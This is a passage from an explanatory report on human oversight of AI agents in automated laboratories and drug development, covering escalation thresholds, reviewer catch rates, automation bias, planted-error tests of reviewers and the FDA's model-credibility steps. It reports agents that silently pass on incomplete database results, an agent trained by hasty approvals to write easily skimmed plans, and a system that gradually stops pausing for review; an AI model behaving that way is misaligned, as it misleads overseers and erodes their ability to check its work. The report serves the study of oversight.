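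A laboratory can reduce the problem by scoring each plan as the agent wrote it, before a reviewer corrects it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording how often reviewers change a proposal as well as how often they approve it. If a chemist corrects the same unit error in every plan before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but the error will reach the robot as soon as the chemist stops checking. Few corrections can also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading the plans. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, suggest planting occasional test cases to check for this.

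A good record can also go out of date. A new model may make different mistakes from the old one, even if it is better on average. The following changes should bring back closer review.

| Change | Review to restore |
|---|---|
| New model, or new instructions or tools for the agent | Approval of every plan, for all the agent's tasks |
| New reagent or organism | A hazard assessment, and approval of each experiment that uses it |
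| New, repaired or reprogrammed instrument | Supervised runs on that instrument, including tests of its stop controls |
| New task or wider limits | Close review of anything the old limits would have refused |
| Incident, near miss or breached limit | Close review of every task that shares the cause, until a fix passes its tests |

*Soei* proposes automatically demoting an agent if its results worsen after a model upgrade. In a laboratory that handles hazardous materials, the first bad result could be an accident, so human review should resume when the model changes, without waiting for results to worsen. The laboratory can shorten this period of review by first having the new model repeat decisions from old campaigns, using saved data.

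Liu and colleagues plan to have the Toronto agent choose reaction conditions, which would be a new task for it. Its record of choosing injections is evidence that it can interpret measurements, but not that it can choose safe reactions. If it takes on this task, a person should go back to approving each choice, at least at first.

### When the system should ask a person

Even a trusted system needs to hand over some decisions to people. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes escalation triggers, which let an agent work alone until it encounters a sign of risk. Four triggers are especially relevant to laboratories.

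The first is low confidence. It can cover almost any decision, but it fails when the agent is confident but wrong, for instance about a unit conversion. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated uncertainty leads to overconfident and fragile decisions. *ALARM* (2025), a system for spotting unusual events, measures uncertainty by having five models interpret the same video and comparing their answers. This is probably better than asking one model how sure it is, although all five could make the same mistake.

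A novelty trigger compares the planned experiment with past ones, so it can catch an unfamiliar reagent even if the agent is confident. But discovery laboratories try new things all the time, so the trigger will fire constantly if every new molecule counts as novel. The laboratory therefore has to define which kinds of novelty should set it off.

A rule that sends irreversible actions to a human for review does not need an estimate of confidence, because people can list the actions in advance. But adding any reagent is irreversible, and asking about each addition would bring back step-by-step approval, so the list should cover only irreversible actions that could do serious harm or destroy scarce material.

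Nearness to a limit is easy to measure, but an alert based on it may leave little time to respond. In the earlier example of a heater with an 80-degree limit and a reaction its software had no information about, an alert at 75 degrees would have come about four minutes before the mixture passed the limit. That is enough time for automatic cooling to work but probably not for a remote supervisor to step in.

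Confidence and novelty triggers also need a threshold, which involves a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. In a numerical example from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), people checking work catch 50.0% of errors if they wrongly flag 5% of sound work, and 78.9% if they wrongly flag 20%. These figures fit a standard model in which the scores for sound and faulty work form two bell curves centred 1.645 standard deviations apart. The table applies the same curves to an agent that makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them faulty.

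| Share of sound decisions interrupted | Unnecessary interruptions | Faulty decisions caught | Faulty decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 5% | 49 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 196 | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 490 | 19 | 1 |

Raising the setting from 5% to 20% adds about 25 unnecessary interruptions for every extra fault caught, and raising it from 20% to 50% adds more than 90. If each interruption takes three minutes, the first increase is worthwhile when catching a fault is worth more than about 75 minutes of the reviewer's time, and the second only when it is worth more than four and a half hours. A spoiled plate might justify the 20% setting, and a possible injury would justify 50% or a rule that always requires approval.

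In practice, nobody will know the curves this precisely, and people may find it hard to agree on the right threshold. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) reports that three people using the same instructions barely agreed on when someone should have interrupted a software agent. Laboratories may do better to base thresholds on measured outcomes, such as spoiled samples and overheated mixtures, than on operators' opinions about when they would have stepped in.

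### The arguments for and against relaxing review

The main argument for relaxing review is that waiting for approval leaves instruments idle, especially overnight. Frequent requests also tire reviewers, who may start approving plans without reading them. Dropping routine requests could leave reviewers more attention for difficult ones.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It describes a system that carries out computational research and writes papers about it. In a comparison of seven levels of human involvement on ten machine-learning topics, having the system ask for help at a few important points, such as experiment design, worked better than either full autonomy or approval at every stage. The comparison judged paper quality, so it is weak evidence about physical safety. The system can also adjust its threshold for pausing, so that it pauses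 less often at stages where the researcher usually approves. This saves time if the researcher reads carefully, but if the researcher approves everything, the system will gradually stop pausing for review.

Keeping human review does not prevent every failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 types of failure, and all 12 occurred at both the lower and the higher level of autonomy. But the level of autonomy did affect how far a failure spread and whether anyone could undo it. This is a reason to relax review first where mistakes stay small and reversible.

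The strongest reason for caution is that no realistic number of clean runs can rule out a rare disaster, so the evidence is weakest for the most harmful failures. People may also lose the ability to take over. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives an example comparing organisations that rely on automatic checkers of different quality. The organisation with the most informative checker missed 8.8% of errors on average, compared with 15.0% for the one with the least informative. But while the checkers were unavailable, the organisation with the most informative checker missed 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other, because it had kept less human capacity in reserve.

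A laboratory can keep some of that capacity by continuing to review a random sample of plans after it relaxes the general rule. At 50 runs a day, checking one plan in 20 means two or three reviews a day. The reviewers stay in practice, and after 120 days they have checked 300 plans from the system as it now operates. If they read the plans properly and found them all sound, the rate of unsound plans is probably below 1%.

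## How well human reviewers catch errors

Reviewing a random sample of plans protects a laboratory only if the reviewers notice the errors in them. A veto also depends on noticing errors, because a chemist who misses one has no reason to refuse the plan.

### Why better automation makes review harder

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can worsen the difficulties with its human operator. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then has to handle the rare, hard failures without doing the daily work that taught people how to handle them. Operators of more reliable machines get less practice before a serious failure.

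*Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) applies this argument to self-driving laboratories. Experienced chemists can draw on years of manual work, whereas students who start with robots may never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong. Google's dye experiment needed this kind of knowledge. The agent flagged poor mixing as a possible cause, but it took a person watching the video to see that dense dye was sinking and that the pipette tips were pressing against the bottom of the wells.

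Skilled people also make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. For example, a chemist who would have chosen 60 degrees may find reasons to accept 90 after reading a plan that proposes it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make human reviewers worse at catching errors. An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for approval. The user, who wants to get the job done, starts to approve without reading closely, and with less practice at checking becomes less able to catch the next error. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in training. If a developer counts every approval as a success, hasty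 approvals will train the agent to write confident plans that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and the evidence they cite comes mostly from office work and programming. Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. This evidence may apply less well to laboratories, because a chemist who still does some experiments by hand may keep more skill than a programmer who has stopped writing code. Mitchell and colleagues give laboratories good reason to test their reviewers, but they don't estimate how many errors those reviewers miss.

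Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because search engine users judge a document, while agent users are asked to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that better explanations will not solve the problem, because an explanation can itself be wrong and can make people trust a bad answer more. A laboratory can partly avoid this by showing the reviewer the measurements as well as the agent's account of them.

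### What researchers have measured

The trials in Toronto, at Ginkgo and at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) measured how well the agents performed. They were not designed to measure a reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of errors a person finds, or to test how time pressure or explanations affect it. The closest evidence comes from PNNL, where an expert engineer still overlooked some of the mistakes in AutoLabs's plans.

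Researchers have measured how far experts agree. *From Answers to States* (2026) describes a test in which three chemists judged each step in 300 records of chemical reasoning by AI models. They labelled each step correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and agreed with one another 90.1% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

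where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.79, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 53% of the time.

Most disputed cases came from tasks with several reasonable answers, such as planning a synthesis. Rule-based software matched the chemists' majority verdict on 87.4% of steps, so it could probably take over much of the routine checking. But agreement doesn't measure the share of errors caught, because three chemists can all miss the same error.

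People can find errors when they know that something went wrong. *TxBench-PP* (2026), which tests agents on the laboratory pharmacology that precedes human trials, reports a manual review of 1,834 failed runs. Of the scientific errors the reviewers could identify, 71% were wrong methods or badly chosen cutoffs. In one task, agents had to identify the kinases (a family of enzymes) that a compound bound strongly. The data supported eight, but the agents kept all 33 with any measurable binding. Each analysis looked plausible. A laboratory reviewer has a harder job because nobody has marked the faulty plans beforehand.

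Brice Dreamer, a consultant to drug manufacturers interviewed in O'Connell's *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, says that AI can produce a document that is complete and convincing but wrong in the most important place. Dreamer advises managers to investigate if review time suddenly falls or the correction rate is zero, because reviewers may have stopped checking.

### A drug-research agent that kept going

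*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, September 2026) describes a chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect (harm to the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts). The agent made a small mistake and carried on. Mukherjee is concerned that an agent can base its next decision on a wrong answer, which then affects the tools it calls and the evidence it uses.

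An agent's search for a molecule's known side effects can fail without any visible error. "No known side effect" could mean that researchers studied the molecule and found none, that nobody has studied it, or that the search used the wrong name. If the agent passes on only "no", neither a reviewer nor a later step can distinguish these cases.

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 confirmed failures across 15 biological and medical databases that agents can use through a shared software collection. In each case, a request appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or misleading information without warning the user. For example, one database of antimicrobial peptides shows on its website how likely each peptide is to burst red blood cells, but the interface that agents use omits this field. An agent could therefore recommend a peptide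 without warning of this risk.

Most of the 91 failures arose before the agent interpreted anything. The databases' interfaces caused 52, and the software connecting those interfaces to the agent caused another 25. A better model would not fix these, because it would receive the same incomplete data. Singh and colleagues also found that the agent usually reported an obvious failure, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that a list might be cut short. The 91 failures came from tests of 198 suspected problems, so they do not show how often ordinary requests fail.

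The best time to check a database lookup is before the agent uses the result. A reviewer would need the molecule's exact identity, the query, the full response, and a comparison of how many records matched with how many were returned. With these, checking might take a minute. Later, the reviewer may see only a recommendation to continue with the molecule, supported by several steps that all rely on the same result.

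Studies of other agents suggest that errors can go unnoticed for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in failed runs by general-purpose agents, the first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the error. In one system, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agent never used it. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) reports that in 68.1% of 116 faulty research runs, the first error came at the first tool call. The test setup partly explains this concentration, but it is still sensible for reviewers to check the first lookup.

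More checking helps only if the checks use independent information. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) compares two runs by Anthropic's Opus 5 model on chemistry tasks. In the failed run, the agent drew one part of a molecule as its mirror image, and the error carried through every later file conversion. Mirror-image molecules contain the same atoms but can act differently in the body. In the successful run, the agent compared its work with the original table and its footnotes. A reviewer who sees only the agent's later files would, like the agent that failed, be checking the work without the original data.

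Reviewers who check only totals can miss a wrong decision. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) compares an agent's decisions when a prediction tool was working correctly and when it was faulty. The tool predicted which of 2,009 compounds would block hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can disturb the heartbeat. The agent had to pick the 402 most likely blockers for measurement, and decide which compounds needed a laboratory test and which could advance without one. One kind of fault changed each of these choices in six of eight cases. Yet the list of 402 still contained 351 known blockers, because every swap replaced one blocker with another. A reviewer would have had to compare the lists compound by compound to notice the change, since the total was the same.

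### The A-Lab's new materials

In 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks, a success rate of 71%. Leonel da Silva and colleagues recount that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, challenged the results in widely read posts on X. A reanalysis by Palgrave and Leslie Schoop concluded that none of the compounds was new and that many of the claims came from errors or reinterpretations in the analysis. *Nature* later published a correction in which the A-Lab team revised the paper's status and acknowledged its limitations.

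The dispute was about identifying the powders, which the robots had mixed and baked as planned. The A-Lab scans each powder with X-rays, and software looks for crystal structures that would explain the pattern of peaks. Different structures can give very similar patterns. For example, two metals might alternate regularly in a predicted compound but be arranged at random in a known one, and a routine scan may not distinguish them. If the software checks only the ordered version, it can report a discovery when the furnace has produced a known material.

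A reviewer could have intervened before the synthesis by searching for known compounds with the same ingredients, including disordered ones. To check the identification after the scan, a crystallographer would have needed the raw pattern, the software's fit and the alternatives it had tested. Reviewers could not have found the problem from the success rate, because the team calculated it from the identifications that were in doubt.

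One person could have checked all 41 claimed compounds in about a week, at an hour each, so time was not the obstacle. Expert review doesn't always catch errors either, since the paper had passed *Nature*'s peer review before Palgrave and Schoop challenged it. But claims of novelty are well suited to a compulsory check by someone outside the team, because there are few of them and nobody needs an answer overnight.

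### The workload of checking 10,000 proposals

Most of an agent's decisions are small, but there are many of them. Suppose a laboratory's agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 1% are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, a rate assumed here for illustration. The reviewer stops 60 errors and misses 40. At two minutes per proposal, the review takes about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

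The reviewer would see a wrong proposal only once every three hours and 20 minutes on average, which makes it hard to stay alert. False alarms add to the work. If the reviewer also objects to 5% of the sound proposals, there would be 495 mistaken objections and 60 correct ones, so about nine in ten objections would be wrong.

If a better agent made only ten errors in 10,000 proposals, the reviewer would see one every 33 hours. If Bainbridge is right, their attention and skill would decline. But even if the catch rate fell by half, to 30%, only seven errors would get through instead of 40. Better automation can therefore make the laboratory safer even if the reviewer gets worse at catching errors, unless the few remaining errors are the most dangerous ones.

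The table compares several ways of reviewing the original 10,000 proposals. The rows with software use a hypothetical tool that flags 20% of sound proposals and 78.9% of faulty ones, the trade-off used earlier for escalation thresholds.

| Arrangement | Hours of review | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 333 | 60 | 40 |
| Two people independently read everything | 667 | 84 | 16 |
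| One person reads a random tenth | 33 | 6 | 94 |
| One person reads what the software flags | 69 | 47 | 53 |
| Two people independently read what the software flags | 137 | 66 | 34 |

Two people reading only the proposals that software flags catch more errors than one person reading every proposal, in less than half the time. This holds only if the software flags the errors that matter and people catch flagged errors as well as they catch others.

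### Sampling and second reviewers

Reviewing a random sample of proposals serves to estimate how often the agent is wrong, though it prevents few errors directly. The estimate must be corrected for errors the reviewer misses. In a sample of 1,000 proposals with ten errors, a reviewer with a 60% catch rate finds six, so the uncorrected estimate is 0.6% instead of 1%. If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 300 proposals, the error rate is probably below 1%. With a 60% catch rate, that limit rises to about 1.7%.

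A second reviewer helps most when the two people miss different errors. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors can't be seen in what the screen shows, for example because the agent has shortened a database response to "no". Each reviewer still catches 60 errors, all among the 70 visible ones. Together they catch about 69 and miss 31, almost twice the 16 in the table. Showing the full response would help more than adding a third reviewer.

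The overlap between two reviewers also gives an estimate of the total number of errors:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each person finds and $m$ is the number they both find. If each finds 60 and they share 36, the estimate is 100, which is correct. In the example with hidden errors they would share about 51, and the estimate would be only about 70. The method cannot count errors that neither person could have seen.

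The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's verdict, so that the two reviews stay independent. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which counters anchoring. For the side-effect question, the reviewer would look up the molecule before opening the agent's answer. That takes longer than two minutes, so it suits a few important decisions. They also want to keep the role of reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from an approval. For example, a chemist whose paper depends on the campaign is a poor choice as its only reviewer.

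Software can act as a second reviewer for some errors. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted wrong references in agents' workflows, so that an agent worked on the wrong item. Having a model recheck the reference cut the spread of these errors by 79%. Locking the item early, to prevent the agent from switching by accident, made a planted error spread up to 8.5 times as much. A laboratory that locks a compound's identity at the start should therefore check it carefully first.

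### Planting errors to test the reviewer

A laboratory can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the real proposals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest a break, a change of task or retraining for reviewers who miss the planted errors.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Catching 60 out of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%. Adding 100 planted errors to 10,000 proposals takes a little over three hours of extra reading time. It also doubles the number of errors the reviewer sees, which may help them stay alert.

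The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A reviewer may easily spot a plan to heat methanol in a sealed vial but miss a 1% solution entered as the pure ingredient. Past campaigns are a good source of realistic errors, such as missing stirring speeds, wrong units and incomplete database results. The software must also block every planted proposal from reaching the robot, even if the reviewer approves it.

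Such a test could also fill some of the gaps in the research. A laboratory could give some reviewers one minute per plan and others five, or show only half of them the agent's explanation, and then compare their catch rates. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may work towards whatever is measured. If the laboratory rewards corrections, for example, reviewers may start making trivial ones.

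### AI Scientist Mission Control

Another approach is to help people decide what to read. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) describe a tool that shows patterns across a large collection of AI-generated research. They tried it on 103 papers by FARS, an automated research system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. Few research groups could read papers carefully at that rate.

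AIMC groups papers by topic, shows how the topics change over time, and maps the weaknesses that reviews mention together. In the FARS papers, low scores were associated with weak comparisons to existing methods, missing related work and poor statistical checks. A supervisor could use these patterns to change the system's instructions once instead of correcting the same fault in dozens of papers. In a laboratory, a similar display might show that most unit errors involve one reagent or instrument.

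The tool's scores and criticisms come from an automated reviewer, PaperReview.ai. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that automated reviewers can repeat the errors of the systems they judge. In the experiment by OpenAI and Ginkgo, a model's scores were also a poor guide to quality. PaperReview.ai gave about 78 of the 103 FARS papers scores between 5.0 and 6.0, so its scores did little to distinguish them.

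Pal and Mueller intend AIMC to direct experts to the work that needs a closer look. It does not check whether a paper's claims are true, and it is better suited to finding a fault that recurs across many papers than to finding a single wrong compound in a list with the right total. A laboratory that used such a tool would still need to send reviewers a random sample of proposals, including ones with good scores, to find out what the scores miss.

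## AI evidence in the decision to test a drug in people

Before a company gives a new compound to a person, it chooses a biological target, selects a compound, tests it in animals and sets a starting dose. AI can contribute to each of these steps. Early on, only the company's own scientists can reject the software's output, but the starting dose must also satisfy people outside the company.

### Who can reject an AI output

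| AI output | Who can reject it | What could reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed target | The project team | Experiments in cells and animals, or sometimes only a trial in patients |
| Ranked list of compounds | Medicinal chemists | Making and testing the compounds near the top |
| Predicted toxicity | The company's toxicologists | Safety studies, if they use a suitable species and examine the right organs |
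| Starting dose for people | The sponsor's pharmacologists and doctors, then regulators and an ethics committee | Close monitoring of the first participants |
| Draft protocol, report or application | The person who signs it | Comparison with the original data |

When software ranks a poor compound too high, chemists discover the mistake by making and testing the compound, and then drop it. No later test reveals that a good compound was ranked too low, because nobody makes it.

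While developing rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, Insilico Medicine's team rejected early molecules that its software had generated and went back for further rounds of design. A record of such rejections is better evidence that human review works than a workflow diagram with a box for expert review.

Companies also use AI in much of what they send to regulators. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, from the agency's drug centre, mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports a later count of more than 800 since 2016. That figure comes from Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official now at Parexel, which runs trials for drug companies. Most of these submissions concern cancer, and companies often use AI to select patients for trials or predict outcomes.

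Computer models can also help set the first human dose. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists a June 2026 draft on using quantitative systems pharmacology, which simulates a drug's effects on the body, to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect. Such models need not use AI, but an error in one could directly affect the dose a volunteer receives.

### Roche's agents for searching old drug programs

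*From Archives to Decisions* (Zheng, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoVerse, a group of agents that answer questions about compounds the drug company Roche has worked on. A team could ask why Roche stopped developing a drug or which organs it harmed, and use the answer when judging a similar compound. The archive in the study goes back more than four decades and holds 15,762 documents on 180 compounds, with roughly 10,000 pages per compound.

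One branch of the system handles animal and other preclinical studies, another clinical trials, and a third the company's strategic decisions. A supervising agent combines their findings and tracks which documents support them. The system's "review agent" is software that filters passages before anyone reads them, keeping a passage only if a ranking program scores it above 0.7 and a language model also judges it relevant. If one branch finds nothing, the system reports that no information was available there. Because an empty result may mean that the search failed, a scientist then has the same difficulty as with the drug-research agent that got a side effect wrong in September 2026.

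Zheng and colleagues describe DiscoVerse as a human-in-the-loop assistant, so a project team should be able to reject its answers. They showed that those answers are often good. Experts judged them in a blinded evaluation, and across seven test questions covering the 180 compounds, the system's recall was at least 0.99 and its precision was between 0.71 and 0.91. It therefore found nearly everything it should have, but 9 to 29 of every 100 things it reported were wrong.

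High recall is the more valuable of the two results. A scientist can catch a false report by opening the linked document, but finding an omission could mean reading all 10,000 pages, about four working weeks at a page a minute. However, a project team with a deadline may pay less attention to the answers than an expert grading them for a study, and may not open the links. Roche could test this by planting wrong answers and counting how many the team rejects before they affect a decision.

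### The study director and the quality assurance unit

Before trying a promising compound in people, a company tests its safety in animals. US good laboratory practice rules (21 CFR Part 58), which cover non-clinical safety studies that support applications to the FDA, require every study to have a study director, a scientist or other professional with suitable training and experience. The director has overall responsibility for the study's technical conduct and for interpreting and reporting its results, and "represents the single point of study control", according to the text published by FindLaw.

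Suppose an AI agent analysing blood tests halfway through a rat study recommends raising the top dose. Before technicians can act on this, the study director has to make sure that the protocol change has the required approval. The director must also make sure that the laboratory follows the approved version and that staff record any unexpected responses in the animals, any unforeseen problems and what they did about those problems. If the agent then drafts the interpretation, the study director is still responsible for it.

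The rules also require a quality assurance unit, which monitors each study for the laboratory's management. According to FindLaw, the unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct that study. It keeps a schedule of all the laboratory's studies and copies of their protocols, and inspects each study at intervals. Management must make sure that the study director learns of any deviations the unit reports and that someone corrects them. Because the unit checks whether a study follows the rules and does not decide whether the compound is safe, a carefully documented study in an unsuitable species could pass its inspection.

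| | Study director | Quality assurance unit | Operator of a self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the role | Federal regulation | Federal regulation | Usually the laboratory's own arrangements |
| Main task | Controls the study and answers for its results | Monitors whether the study follows the rules | Approves limits, supervises runs and deals with faults |
| Independence | Directs the work | Separate from the people doing the work | May depend on the results for a paper or product |
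| Change of plan | Ensures that it has approval | Holds a copy of the protocol to compare with the work | Depends on the software and local habits |

At the self-driving laboratory in Toronto, the researcher operating the system could raise the injection limit without a new approval. In a Part 58 study, the director would have had to get the change approved, and an independent unit with a copy of the original protocol could have noticed the difference. Part 58 does not cover exploratory work on whether a compound has any use, so laboratories doing this kind of chemistry would have to adopt these safeguards voluntarily. Two research groups could do this cheaply by inspecting each other's campaigns.

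Giving the operator the title of study director would not be enough, because a study director starts from a protocol that fixes most of the choices, whereas an operator may have to answer for experiments that an agent chose overnight. An operator can reasonably answer for those experiments only if the approved limits rule out choices that need a person's judgement.

### The FDA's seven steps for judging a model

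Good laboratory practice makes someone responsible for a study but does not show how far to trust an AI model's output. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) proposes a way to judge this for AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for use in regulatory decisions. The FDA uses "credibility" to mean trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance in one particular use, so a company can't establish that a model is credible in general.

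The FDA's main example is Drug A, a hypothetical drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants so that they can go home.

Step 1 is to define the question. Here, the question is which participants are at low risk and don't need inpatient monitoring. Step 2 is to define the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence people will consider. The sponsor proposes using the model to predict each participant's risk before dosing, based on their laboratory results and other characteristics, and using that prediction alone to decide who stays for monitoring.

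In step 3, the sponsor assesses the model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how severe and how probable the harm from a wrong answer would be. The sponsor rates the consequence without considering how the model is used, so a good model can't lower that rating.

For Drug A, the model's influence is high because its output is the only basis for deciding who goes home. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because someone could have a life-threatening reaction away from proper treatment, so the model risk is high. The FDA's second example is a camera system that checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. The consequence of a wrong decision is again high, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch before releasing it. This makes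 the model's influence low and its risk medium.

In step 4 the sponsor plans how to test the model, with more detail and stricter standards for a riskier one. The plan describes the model, the data used to develop it and how it was trained. It also sets out how the sponsor will test the finished model on separate data, for instance from a different trial, and give every performance figure with a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the FDA wants the test to measure how well they perform together. The sponsor carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results and any departures from the plan in step 6. Step 7 is to decide whether the model is good enough for the proposed use.

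### Working through the inpatient-monitoring example

The FDA's examples stop at step 3, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction. The model correctly predicts a reaction for 90% of them and no reaction for 80% of the others.

| | Would have the reaction | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in hospital | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Go home | 5 | 760 | 765 |
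| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Using the model, 760 people avoid an unnecessary night in hospital, but five have a life-threatening reaction at home. An accuracy figure would not show this trade-off. The model is right about 805 of the 1,000 participants, whereas a rule that sent everyone home would be right about 950.

The sponsor also has to show that the model recognises 90% of the people at risk, and early trials provide few cases to test it on. Rentosertib's phase I trial had 78 volunteers. If 5% of them had such a reaction, there would be about four cases. A model that identified all four could still miss as many as 53% of future cases, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 59 reactions with none missed, which would require roughly 1,180 participants at the same reaction rate.

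A sponsor with so little evidence should probably conclude at step 7 that its model is inadequate. The FDA lists five possible responses when either the sponsor or the agency finds the evidence inadequate. The sponsor can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test the model more rigorously or give it more data, add controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the proposed use. For Drug A, controls might include a wearable monitor and a room close to the hospital. The simplest revision is to keep all participants in hospital for this trial, record what the model would have advised, and use the results to test the model.

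Adding other evidence could mean asking a doctor to review each person the model recommends sending home. If the doctor independently recognises three of the five people at risk, only two go home, but all five do if the doctor accepts whatever the model recommends. The sponsor might rate the model's influence as lower in both cases, because a doctor formally makes the decision. This is the weakest part of the framework as a form of human oversight, and it is why testing the person and model together is so important. The sponsor should test the doctor on cases the model got wrong, and should not count the review as reducing the model's influence until the doctor catches a good share of those errors.

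A model that passes may also get worse later. For example, a new hospital might measure blood samples differently or enroll older patients than those in the original data. The FDA recommends that companies keep monitoring models they use over a long period, and repeat some of the tests if a change affects a model's performance.

### The guidance is still a draft

The FDA does not appear to have finalised the guidance. Its list of new guidance documents for 2026 shows no final version up to October 20, and its drug centre still describes the document as a draft. Even a final version would not be binding, and sponsors could use another approach that satisfies the law. The agency's power to block a trial comes from other rules. Under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so finding a final version may require different search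 terms.

In July 2026, PharmaVoice reported that several senior officials had left the FDA but that its policies on companies' use of AI had not changed. Fakhouri told the outlet that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year. The FDA also plans a separate document on checking AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

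The FDA has proposed a pilot program on AI in early-phase trials. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics asked for clearer aims and a governance structure with specific measures and goals. Their request seems reasonable, since early-phase trials typically have the small numbers that make the Drug A model hard to test.

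Vague guidance can also lead companies to check too much. In *A former AI regulator, now in industry* (Trang, 2026), Fakhouri, who helped write the 2025 draft guidance, says the FDA meant to be flexible but companies read it as conservatively as possible. Fakhouri gives the example of using Anthropic's Claude to translate code from one programming language to another. Lawyers often tell companies to validate such a tool under software rules from 2002, which in the past meant taking a screenshot of every click. Screenshots don't show whether the translated code works, so the reviewer's time would be better spent running both versions on the same data and comparing the results. Fakhouri wants the FDA to publish more worked examples.

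### The exclusion of drug discovery

The draft guidance does not cover AI in drug discovery, where PharmaVoice noted that companies commonly use it. Whether a model is covered depends on how a company uses it. A toxicity predictor is not covered when chemists use it to decide which molecules to make, but it is covered when the sponsor submits its predictions to justify running fewer animal studies, a use the FDA lists among its examples.

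The guidance also leaves out tools that only make a company's operations more efficient, such as those that help to write a submission, provided their use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A drafting agent that left a liver finding out of a safety summary could affect patients, so the boundary is not entirely clear. The FDA encourages sponsors to ask if they are unsure. Whether or not the guidance covers the tool, someone needs to compare the draft with the study data before signing it.

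The argument for excluding discovery models from FDA evidence requirements is that later testing should catch early mistakes. A compound needs safety data before a trial whether it came from an AI model, a chemist or a plant. A badly chosen target mostly costs the company money, and most compounds never reach people. If the FDA required evidence for every discovery model, companies would spend much of their effort documenting decisions about molecules they had already abandoned.

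Critics can reply that early predictions help determine which safety tests a company runs. Some tests are standard, such as checks for effects on the heart, but the choice of species, the dose range and the organs examined most closely depend partly on what the team expects to find.

Suppose software wrongly predicts that rats and people break down a compound in the same way. In people it turns into a substance that damages the liver, but in rats it does not. The team tests it in rats, which tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram. A common method divides a rat dose by about 6.2 to allow for body size, and then by 10 as a safety margin:

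$$\frac{50}{6.2 \times 10} \approx 0.8 \text{ milligrams per kilogram}$$

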